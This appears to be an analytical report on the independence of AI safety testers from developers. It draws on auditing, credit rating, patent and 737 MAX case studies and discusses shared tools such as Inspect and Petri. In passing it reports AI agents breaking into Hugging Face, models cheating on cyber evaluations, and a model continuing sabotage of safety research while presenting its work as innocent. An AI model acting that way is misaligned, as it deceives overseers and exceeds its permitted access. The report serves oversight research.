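Friendship is also partly an incentive, because a tester may want a conclusion to look reasonable to friends at the company and will find it unpleasant to write that their work is careless. Common training works differently, because staff may learn the same idea of a good safety question before either side employs them. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs people early in their careers with established researchers. Transformer reported that applications had risen about twentyfold in three years and that the admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's.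 If developers and testers both recruit from a programme like this, many of their staff will have learnt from the same mentors.

Shared beliefs, methods and training can lead developers and outside testers to make the same errors, even when no one has a reason to go easy on the developer. Hoping for a job at the developer or owning its shares does harm only by giving testers an incentive to be lenient. The same is true of friendship, if wanting to stay on good terms counts as an incentive.

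This distinction is not absolute. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, drawing on research into expert judgement, that interests and commitments can influence what an expert notices and which evidence they pursue, even without conscious intent. Someone who hopes for a job may therefore fail to see a fault, as well as play it down. The remedies differ, however. Kalkar and colleagues think disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but find political and ideological ones harder to identify and contain. Cooling-off periods have the same limit, because a person who waits a year before changing jobs will still know and believe much the same things.

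In the previous section's invented example, the developer misses 20 of a model's 100 faults. A tester who uses the same method finds only seven of those 20, while a tester whose misses are independent finds 16. The independent tester would have to hide nine of those 16 to be as little use as an honest tester who works like the developer. A tester who hides faults will probably choose the ones that embarrass the developer most, which may also be the most dangerous. Even so, rules that only stop testers from hiding faults could fail to address the larger loss, which is the faults they miss because they share the developer's methods.

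### "Monoculture" and the replies to it

The best-known recent version of this criticism comes from Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. Kalkar and colleagues quote their 2026 work on third-party assessment, which finds "much cultural or social entanglement" between many current evaluators and developers' staff, who often share professional and social networks and have "similar schools of thought" about AI risks. Bogen and her colleagues warn of a "monoculture" that doesn't scrutinise evaluation methods and findings closely enough.

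This complaint covers two problems. Entanglement could make testers reluctant to criticise people they know. Similar schools of thought could lead testers and developers' staff to make the same mistakes even if they had never met, as students in Virginia and California did in their programs.

The field's history makes the second problem believable. Transformer traces modern work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI act in line with human values, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Many prominent researchers credit his writings with bringing them into the field. Academics mostly ignored it until recently, and Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. People in the field responded by building their own training programmes,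 funding and ways of publishing. Their donors often have close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money can do the most good. These arrangements let researchers work much faster than universities do, but they also meant that a young researcher could get trained, funded and published without persuading anyone outside the field.

Other critics of AI evaluation have set out three conditions that they think evaluators fail to meet. Evaluators should have a different culture from developers, or they will care about the same failures and test for the same things. Their staff should not have too many friends at the developers, or they will want to seem reasonable to those friends. Their staff should also not depend on developers for their next job, or criticizing them could damage their careers. These critics accept that having a few senior people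 from industry can be good, but they object to the overall pattern.

One reply is that the pool of experts is small, so a regulator who wants people who understand the system must hire people who have worked on it. American financial regulators recruit from Wall Street for this reason. Kalkar and colleagues agree that the pool is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' staff and contractors, but they treat this as a weakness to correct. The small pool explains the overlap but does not reduce the blind spots that come with it. However, using outsiders to avoid those blind spots has a drawback, since an outsider with too little skill can add less than a tester who thinks like the developer.

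The size of the pool also depends on what counts as expertise. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, for example, takes specialised knowledge that many people outside the AI industry have. Kalkar and colleagues want teams to include people who know the settings where AI is used, and cite a proposal that accessibility tests should involve people with disabilities. Few of these people will have worked for a developer. They could work alongside someone who knows how to get the most out of a model, but could not replace them.

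A second defence is that many of those who left a developer did so because they disagreed with it. Barnes was an open critic inside OpenAI and thought she would be more effective outside, which is good evidence that she was not biased in the company's favour when she left. But people can think their employer takes a danger too lightly and still share its view of what the danger is. Someone who quits because the company is doing too little about loss of control is likely to go and test for loss of control.

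Defenders also say that critics should judge evaluators by what they do rather than whom they know. Otherwise, they argue, a tester becomes suspect because a founder later joined a start-up, and the start-up becomes suspect because its research might make AI more capable. Critics answer that a connection can make shared views more likely even if it proves nothing, and that conduct takes time to document, especially when organisations keep much of it private.

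The defenders are right about leniency. A tester that publishes damaging findings about its friends has shown that friendship did not stop it, as METR did in 2026 with its report on OpenAI's agents. The defenders' argument is weaker for blind spots, because when a tester never thought of a danger, there is no bad decision to criticise. Nobody can find such a gap from a list of former employers either, but the list can give someone a reason to check the tester's tasks for omissions.

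### Fourteen careers at METR

The closest thing to a count of METR's staff came out of an argument over whether METR had absorbed talent that other safety projects needed. A METR employee replied that only two or three of its current staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Someone who knew the field then went through the staff list, recognised about half the names as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years, and described the careers of 14 of them.

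The employee accepted most of these histories but said they missed the point. One person had come straight from an undergraduate degree and another partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science. Others had worked for grant-makers or in non-technical jobs. The employee conceded that an earlier wording of the claim was too strong.

The two were counting different things. If the worry is that METR takes researchers from other projects, former full-time technical jobs are the right measure, and the employee's answer is good. If the worry is shared blind spots, years spent in the same circle matter more. The undergraduate had already worked on AI safety projects at university. The doctoral student had held summer fellowships at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, two of the oldest institutions in the field.

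The 14 careers also show where the overlap comes from. The list names only two people who had worked for OpenAI and mentions no other developer. Three had been at Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley. Two had been at each of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded both OpenAI and Apollo Research.

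This is a poor sample, because whoever compiled it picked people they recognised from the field. It may leave out lesser-known staff who came from developers, and it certainly leaves out staff with no connection to AI safety. But it suggests that counting staff who used to work for a developer, the obvious measure of independence, would miss much of what testers and developers have in common. Much of that comes from a handful of institutes and funders that people on both sides were involved with when they were young.

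### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

The concern so far has been what people bring to a tester, but information can also leave a developer through such ties. In autumn 2026, three researchers lost their jobs in a dispute over how that happened.

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. In 2025, before joining the company, Balesni and Korbak led a paper on chains of thought, the notes that many AI models write as they work through a problem. People can read these notes for signs that a model is planning to misbehave, and the paper urged developers to keep this possible. Wang was a co-author, as were senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

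The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In summer 2026 Greenblatt, still at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid new designs that reason at length without writing the steps down. Balesni shared it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the company's chief scientist. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

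OpenAI let METR investigate an incident in July in which hundreds of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs. METR's team spent six days in OpenAI's offices, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Inside OpenAI, Korbak argued that METR would get too little access, while a vice president, Mia Glaese, wanted to ensure that outsiders could not see the company's intellectual property. Korbak and Greenblatt wrote to each other on OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, a private messaging app.

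On 1 September, days after METR's report came out, the news site The Information claimed that a new technique had made OpenAI's latest model, Astra, more powerful but had made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three researchers.

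Each of them reported a different reason for the firing. Korbak wrote, in a post that Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and never removed it when she asked, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it at once.

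All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies having been The Information's source. On 8 October, the three wrote to OpenAI's leadership that they feared the company would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access, as reported in Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

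OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* carries the full statement. In it, the leaders deny that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and say that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access as such, which seems hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she was given. Forlini found that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the researchers' communication with METR.

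Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has not said which information it means or who received it, and the researchers' denial cannot be checked against messages that have vanished. thezvi observed that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, and attributed this to OpenAI's track record, which is a reason for distrust but not evidence about this case.

Korbak and Greenblatt were on opposite sides of an outside investigation and talked through a private channel as well as the official one. Balesni and Greenblatt had been working on nearly the same proposal. Contacts like these can save a tester from having to guess which records exist and whom to ask for them, and can partly make up for a contract that grants little access. But the people involved agreed beforehand that hidden reasoning was among the most important dangers. They may well be right. If OpenAI's records showed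 some other danger that none of them had thought about, exchanging more messages would not have helped them find it.

The dismissals could make matters worse. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. If informal contact stops, testers will lose information from inside the developers but will still share beliefs and training with them.

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how their staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic partly did this in October, when it agreed to give METR staff nearly the same access as an employee and told its own staff to share information with them. It made exceptions for some subjects it considered especially likely to leak, including the architecture of its models. Balesni and Greenblatt were most worried about architecture, because it helps determine whether anyone can read a model's reasoning.

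## What auditing, credit rating and aircraft certification show

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI testers go easier on companies they later join. Researchers have measured this in several older professions, where records show who changed jobs and what they had decided beforehand. A high approval rate does not prove favouritism, because the approvals may have been deserved. The better studies therefore compare how one person treated a future employer with how they treated other companies, or compare how two people judged the same case.

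### Auditors who join their clients

Companies often hire a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director, and the partner's old colleagues then audit a company that the partner helps run. In *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals*, Menon and Williams (2004) compared the accruals of companies with and without such a partner in 1998 and 1999. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that it has recorded but not yet received or paid in cash, such as sales on credit. Managers have some freedom in estimating accruals, so they can use them to make profits look better. The researchers estimated each company's normal accruals with a standard statistical model and treated the rest as abnormal. Companies with a former partner had larger abnormal accruals, both in the direction that raises profits and in overall size, after the researchers controlled for other likely causes.

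This suggests that the auditors were more lenient, but there are other explanations. A former partner knows which accounting choices auditors usually accept, and could stay just within those limits without any favour from old colleagues. Companies that already wanted to push up their profits may have been keener to hire former partners. A company with an unusual business may also have large abnormal accruals for good reason.

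Geiger (2002) reported in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that companies that hired senior finance staff from their current auditor had larger abnormal accruals than companies that hired from other audit firms or elsewhere. People from other audit firms have similar training but no old colleagues on the audit team, so accounting skill is a less likely explanation for the difference. But the result looks fragile, because papers that Geiger co-wrote in 2005 and 2006 found no link between hiring a finance chief from the auditor and the quality of accruals.

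Lennox (2005), in *Audit quality and executive officers' affiliations with CPA firms*, looked at companies with executives who had once worked for the company's audit firm. In 71.3 per cent of these cases, an auditor had gone to work for a client. In the others, the company had hired an executive's old audit firm. Both kinds of company were significantly more likely than others to get a clean opinion, meaning the auditor had no reservations about the accounts. In the second kind, the executive can't have won the job by going easy on the company's accounts, because the firm was not yet auditing them. The clean opinions could be due to friendship, a shared idea of what good accounts look like, or the executive keeping better accounts.

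There is evidence for that last possibility. Accounting Today's *Audit Committees Not Compromised by Big Four Alumni, Says Study* describes research on former partners of the four largest accounting firms who sat on the audit committees of companies that their old firms audited. An audit committee is the group of directors who oversee the audit. Companies with such a committee member were 21 per cent less likely to misstate their results, and 26 per cent less likely to be late in reporting serious weaknesses in their financial controls. Careful companies may be more likely to appoint former auditors, so the appointments may not have caused the difference. But the figures are evidence against the idea that past ties to an audit firm always weaken oversight. A former auditor on the committee can use inside knowledge to ask better questions, though the same knowledge can help a former auditor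 who prepares a company's accounts to get them approved.

American audit firms also used to review one another's work, until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led to independent inspections. Critics thought that reviewers from the same profession would not be credible. Hilary and Lennox (2005) found that audit firms gained clients after a clean review and lost clients after a critical one, and concluded that the reviews gave clients credible information. Clients could be wrong to trust a review, so this is only indirect evidence that the reviewers were accurate. It is even weaker evidence that they could notice mistakes the whole profession shared, because a reviewer who applies the profession's standards can catch a firm that breaks them but will probably miss a fault in the standards.

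### Rating analysts and patent examiners

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and several agencies often grade the same company. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) used this overlap to study analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. Suppose an analyst rates a company one step higher than another agency does, and the gap grows to two steps shortly before the analyst joins the company. The extra step is the suspected favour, because if the company's finances had improved, the other agency should have raised its rating as well.

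Cornaggia and colleagues found that these analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs. They found no sign that the same analysts inflated other companies' ratings, so general optimism does not explain the result. Market measures of credit quality indicated that the future employers' ratings became less informative. If the analysts had known something good about these companies that the other agency had missed, the ratings should have become more informative.

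That is convincing evidence of favouritism, but the method measures only differences between the two agencies, so it cannot detect errors they share. If both rate a company two steps too high because neither understands its debts, the gap between their ratings is zero.

*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) studied credit rating analysts who moved to investment banks, which often hire from rating agencies. These analysts were more accurate on average than their colleagues, but not on securities that their future employer had underwritten, meaning that it had arranged their sale to investors. Kempf concluded that the prospect of a bank job may, on average, strengthen the incentive to rate accurately. Barney Frank, a former congressman, had argued that nobody would criticize a bank and then hope that it would hire them.

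The largest of these studies, *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018), examined patent decisions at the US Patent and Trademark Office. It covered over 10,000 examiners and more than a million applications, and about 1,000 of the examiners left to join law firms, according to Boult's *Granted patents a result of revolving door*. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners.

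Expertise doesn't easily explain that timing, because examiners don't become less expert in a recession. Better applications don't explain the leniency either, because later patents cited the affected patents less often, which is a common sign of lower quality. The affected patents were also broader. A patent's claims define what it protects, and examiners can make an applicant drop some of them. In one set of estimates, Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners removed 1.42 fewer claims when the applicant was a firm that later hired them, although some estimates in that set shrank when the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases.

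### SEC lawyers with an eye on private practice

An official who wants a better job can also try to win it by being tough. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) compares this idea with the usual suspicion that such officials go easy. SEC lawyers have a reason to show their skill by pursuing cases hard if private law firms want expert litigators, but a reason to hold back if the firms reward favours.

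The published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, traces the careers of 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Overall, the results fit the idea that lawyers showed off their skill, though there is some evidence of favours. Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012) reports that, in an early version of the paper, lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC tended to be more aggressive in referring matters to the Justice Department or naming chief executives as defendants.

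Talent could produce the same pattern without any change in motive, because the most capable lawyers would both win more and get the best private jobs. Measurement is another difficulty, and *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"* (Hayes, 2015) considers how the researchers measured both the lawyers' incentives and the quality of oversight. For AI testing, the most important gap is that the researchers looked only at lawyers involved in litigation, as Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, pointed out in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts S.E.C*. Current and former SEC staff were often in contact long before an investigation reached litigation. If a lawyer quietly drops an inquiry, or never thinks to open one, no case enters the data. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* adds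 that subtle effects may not suit this kind of quantitative study.

These results probably differ partly because of who does the hiring. Rating analysts and patent examiners made decisions that directly benefited their future employers. The SEC lawyers were suing companies, but the jobs were at law firms, which could use someone who knew how the SEC builds a case. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) notes that researchers' conclusions about such moves vary by agency.

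### Four seconds in the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a better example of what happens when two organisations share a mistaken belief. The aircraft had software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface on the tail. MCAS activated if either of two sensors indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, one sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

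Before certification, Boeing had to classify how dangerous it would be if MCAS switched on by mistake, because this determined how much protection the design needed. It chose "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem and counter it at once. It made the same assumption for all its models, following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft. The FAA told manufacturers to assume that "the pilot will take immediate action" to relieve heavy forces on the controls.

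The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains where the timing came from. The FAA set up this review panel with members from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. FAA guidance often allowed one second for a pilot to recognise a fault and three more to react. These figures were instructions for test pilots to wait that long before recovering from a fault they knew was coming. Manufacturers seem to have used them to predict how fast airline pilots would respond to an unexpected fault. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move it only a little over one degree, which a pilot should have been able to overcome.

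The panel found no studies to support the FAA's figures. The three-second allowance went back decades, to a time when crews constantly watched the autopilot. The FAA's own research had found that private pilots could take many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study had found that airline pilots also took much longer than the guidance allowed, even when they expected the event. Yet the guidance required manufacturers to justify their figure for recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

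Boeing's simulator tests might have exposed the mistake, but they moved the stabiliser as MCAS would without simulating the sensor failure that could trigger it. The test pilots therefore did not face the shaking control column or the speed and altitude warnings that came with the false readings in flight. These made the real emergencies hard. On the Lion Air flight just before the crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. They landed safely, but they too did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The panel added that neither Boeing's test pilots nor the FAA's evaluation pilots were representative of airline pilots, so even a separate FAA trial using the agency's own pilots might have given a misleading result.

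The NTSB warned that aircraft certified outside the United States might have the same weakness, because the FAA coordinates its standards with foreign regulators.

The case also involved pressure and dependence. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to a unit of about 1,500 people at Boeing, while the FAA office that oversaw the company had 45. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing engineers who made decisions on the FAA's behalf. Boeing scattered its description of MCAS across the documents it submitted, and did not update the safety assessment when it extended the software to low speeds. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

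These failures help explain why nobody caught the problem in time, but not why the regulator's guidance contained the same assumption. The guidance was older than MCAS and applied to other manufacturers too. An FAA engineer with no ties to Boeing who followed it would have accepted the four-second assumption. That engineer might still have caught a different fault. The panel thought a fuller FAA review would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise or lower the nose. A second check that shares an assumption with the manufacturer can still find other faults, but it misses those that depend on that assumption.

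### Cultural capture

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gets its regulator to serve its interests through money, jobs or political pressure. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), law professor James Kwak described a less obvious form. He argued that regulators can sincerely come to share an industry's views without being offered anything. In his view, people more readily adopt the views of those they see as part of their own group, consider superior in wealth, intellect or social standing, or know personally. The critics who worry about a "monoculture" among AI testers and developers have a similar concern.

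It is plausible that regulators absorb the outlook of the industry they oversee, but this is hard to prove. A regulator who agrees with the industry may have absorbed its outlook, may want a job there, or may have heard a good argument, and the decision looks the same in each case. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to find similar regulators who heard the same argument from people of different status or closeness, and to know whether the argument was wrong. Historical records rarely allow such a comparison.

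Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, called earlier research on SEC enforcement staff inconclusive and looked instead at the heads of the agency's divisions. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's summary, they think these officials' moves may expose the agency to cultural bias. This claim about risk does not show that any particular decision would have been different.

It is much easier to measure which outsiders an agency exchanges staff with. An article in ProMarket reports that lawyers don't move between the SEC and the leading firms that sue companies on behalf of investors, even though the two kinds of work need similar skills and one of those firms earned more per lawyer than the leading defence firms. SEC lawyers do move to firms that defend companies, so any outlook they pick up through their careers probably comes from the defence side. A count of AI testers who came from developers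 would be more informative alongside a count of those who had worked for people harmed by AI products or had investigated fraud.

The 737 MAX case does not prove cultural capture. An agency can keep an old figure in its guidance because nobody has checked it, rather than because its staff admire the industry or want to please it.

### What carries over to AI testing

The rating and patent studies give good reason to worry about a tester's employee who is about to join the developer under test. They give little reason to distrust everyone who once worked for a developer, because the analysts favoured their future employers but not the other companies they rated. The evidence from auditing, where people kept ties to a former firm, is more mixed.

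It is less clear whether an AI tester who wants a job at a developer would behave like a patent examiner or like an SEC lawyer. Developers may want to hire people who are good at finding faults, but they gain much less from a damaging public report than from a private warning before release. A tester might therefore search hard for faults and then agree too easily to redactions or changes in wording. To check for this, researchers would need the private findings, the published findings and a record of later job moves. American law has required rating agencies to disclose when analysts join companies they helped to rate, and Cornaggia and colleagues used those disclosures, but nobody seems to keep a similar register for AI testers.

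The sizes of the effects do not carry over to AI testing. An examiner's 1.42 claims have no equivalent in a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Auditors, rating analysts and patent examiners also mostly apply established standards to cases they are given, while an AI tester often has to decide what to look for. When the tester has to choose the questions, leniency is a smaller part of what can go wrong, and the faults that nobody thinks to look for probably matter more.

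The studies of job moves can reveal little about those faults, because most of them measure whether one person was more lenient than colleagues or rivals, which assumes that the profession's normal standard is correct. Detecting a shared error requires comparing the testers' judgements with what later happens, as Kempf did when she measured the accuracy of ratings. AI testers have far fewer outcomes to learn from than rating agencies or airlines do, and it would be unacceptable to wait for a disaster to get more.

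In the 737 MAX case, however, people could have found the mistake before anyone died by noticing that Boeing and the FAA both relied on a four-second response and asking which studies supported it. An outside tester can do the same with a developer's safety argument. If the tester and developer both accept that human supervisors would notice a misbehaving AI agent in time to stop it, the tester can ask how long supervisors take when they aren't expecting trouble and several other alarms are going off.

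## Evaluation software, benchmarks and AI graders used on both sides

Boeing and the FAA shared a mistaken assumption because both worked from the same guidance. AI testers can take on a developer's assumptions more directly, by downloading software that has them built in. Much of a modern test is software, and a lot of it is free.

The harm from labs and outside testers sharing evaluation tools depends on which tools they share. They can easily copy four parts of a test: the evaluation harness, the set of tasks, the grader, and the tools for searching the records afterwards. Testers who share only a harness mostly share its bugs, which can be serious, but everyone agrees that a bug should be fixed once someone finds it. Testers who share tasks and graders also share a view of what counts as bad behaviour, and the software won't report an error if that view is too narrow.

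### Inspect, the common harness

JJ Allaire led the development of Inspect, an evaluation harness, as an employee of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *Case Study* (Allaire, 2024) introduces him as a programmer who had already worked on RStudio, a popular open-source project. He is now a founder at Meridian Labs, a non-profit that develops the harness with the institute, according to UK AISI's *Inspect*. Allaire told UK AISI that he had accepted contributions from hundreds of users.

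Several of the main outside testers use Inspect, an evaluation harness that the UK AISI, a government institute, started. METR calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations, and Apollo Research replaced its own framework with it. The UK AISI list of Inspect extensions includes Transluce's tool for searching transcripts and Meridian's package for running Claude Code and Codex CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. It also includes Petri, which Anthropic wrote to audit its own models. The UK AISI has built some of its tests on Petri.

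Suppose Inspect had a bug that stopped every command after five minutes. A model that needed ten minutes to crack a password would fail in tests run by the institute, METR and any developer using Inspect. They would all underestimate the model's hacking ability by the same amount, and their matching results would seem to confirm each other.

Harness bugs leave traces in the logs, such as a command that timed out. They can also show up when a tester using different software gets a different score. This second check weakens each time another organisation moves to Inspect. When Apollo Research ran its own framework, a difference between its scores and the institute's could have exposed a bug in either program. But a private framework with a few users probably has more bugs than one with hundreds of contributors.

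A harness also has settings that require judgement, such as how many attempts a model gets and which tools it can use. A user who keeps the defaults adopts someone else's judgement, and nobody will report those choices as bugs.

### Wrong answers in a shared benchmark

Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. If the answer key for one of them contains a wrong answer, every tester who uses it will mark a model's correct answer wrong, even if the testers are otherwise independent.

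MMLU is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects that developers and researchers used for years to compare models' general knowledge. *Are We Done with MMLU?*, a 2024 paper by Aryo Gema and colleagues, reported a manual recheck of thousands of the questions and estimated that about 6.5 per cent of the benchmark's questions contained an error. In virology, a subject of particular concern to safety testers, 57 per cent of the questions examined contained an error. Some questions had the wrong answer in the key, while others were unclear or had more than one correct answer.

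Rerunning the benchmark could not have revealed errors in the answer key, because every run used the same key. A tester might have noticed that several strong models gave the same "wrong" answer to a question. But models also make the same mistakes as each other, so someone who knows virology has to read the question to determine whether the key or the models are wrong.

Faulty tasks can also make a model look more capable than it is. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the hidden flag by a shortcut gets the same score as one that broke into the system as intended. Anyone who reuses a task with such a shortcut will get inflated scores too, until someone checks how the model reached the flag.

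### What the UK institute changed in Petri

Petri has an AI model make up the test as it goes along, instead of using fixed questions like an ordinary benchmark. A researcher describes a situation in a few lines, and a model called the auditor acts it out by playing the user, inventing tools for the model under test, and writing the results those tools return. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deception or helping with harmful requests. Anthropic built tools of this kind because there are far more possible behaviours than researchers can test by hand.

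Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 ready-made scenarios. Someone who installs Petri and runs it unchanged therefore shares Anthropic's scenarios, instructions to the auditor and criteria for bad behaviour, as well as the software that runs the tests.

When Anthropic released Petri, it noted that the UK institute had already used an early version to build evaluations for its own testing. By November 2025, the institute had written its own software on top of Petri and used it to test three Claude models, as described in UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account and also reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.

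Souly and colleagues found that Petri's simulations were often unrealistic. The auditor would invent suspiciously convenient tools, return obviously fake results, or behave unlike a real user. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, which could make the results worthless. The researchers studied the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and used what they learned to build an imitation of Claude Code as it might run inside Anthropic.

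To check the imitation, they took records of the institute's work with Claude Code, had a model summarise the tasks, and ran those tasks through their software. They showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time. When they compared their sabotage scenarios with the same scenarios run in the original Petri, Sonnet 4.5 picked Petri's version as the more artificial 74 per cent of the time. But models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary work, partly because the situations were sensitive.

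The institute also wrote its own scenarios. In each one, the model worked as a research assistant at an AI company and had a chance to sabotage safety research. The scenarios varied in the purpose of the research, the model's task, whether the work threatened to replace the model, and whether a person was involved. These substantial changes show more independence of judgement than running Petri unchanged would have.

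The developer still had some influence on the tests. Souly and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor throughout because it had done best in their early trials. That is a sensible reason, but it means an Anthropic model devised the conversations used to test Anthropic's models. When Sonnet 4.5 was also the model under test, it produced both sides of the conversation. If Claude models tend not to come up with a particular temptation, the auditor will probably not include it in the tests.

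The auditor could also cause the behaviour it was looking for. It had instructions to find misalignment, and it sometimes rewrote harmless tasks to make them objectionable. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to solve pupils' homework instead of helping the pupils learn, and some models refused to take part. The team removed those instructions from some tests to measure their effect. Anyone who borrowed the instructions without reading the transcripts could have reported the refusals as a property of the models.

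### Flags that people check and silences that they don't

The institute used an AI grader to look for sabotage in the transcripts, and it flagged a small number. People reviewed a sample of the flagged transcripts and found that all were false alarms, mostly because the model had a reasonable justification for doing the work imperfectly. Souly and colleagues found it hard to tune the grader without a confirmed case of sabotage, so they relied on human review instead.

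In the next round, UK AISI tested four newer Claude models in 297 scenarios for *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. It again found no model that began sabotage on its own, and again attributed the grader's few flags to grader error.

Human review of flagged transcripts corrects false alarms, but to find sabotage that the grader missed, people also have to read transcripts it did not flag. A fairly small random sample can be enough. If the grader had overlooked something serious in 5 per cent of the transcripts it passed, a person who read 60 of them at random would have a 95 per cent chance of reading at least one that contained it. At 1 per cent, they would have to read about 300. They would also have to recognise the problem, which is harder if they share the definition of sabotage used in the grader's instructions.

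The institute also added a quite different test, in which it gave each model a record of work where an AI had already begun to sabotage a project. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent, and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued from a record that included reasoning about sabotage, in 65 per cent of cases it presented its work as innocent while its private reasoning was about sabotage, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute stressed that such a situation might never arise in real use. Still, this test showed clear differences between the four models, while the standard scenarios had found nothing in any of them.

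### Nine graders worth two

A tester who distrusts the developer's grader could use another company's model, or a panel of several models. This works well only if the models make different mistakes.

In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that on some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than that. Another 2025 study, by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, found that models from different companies gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, and that AI judges' scores were unreliable where people disagreed.

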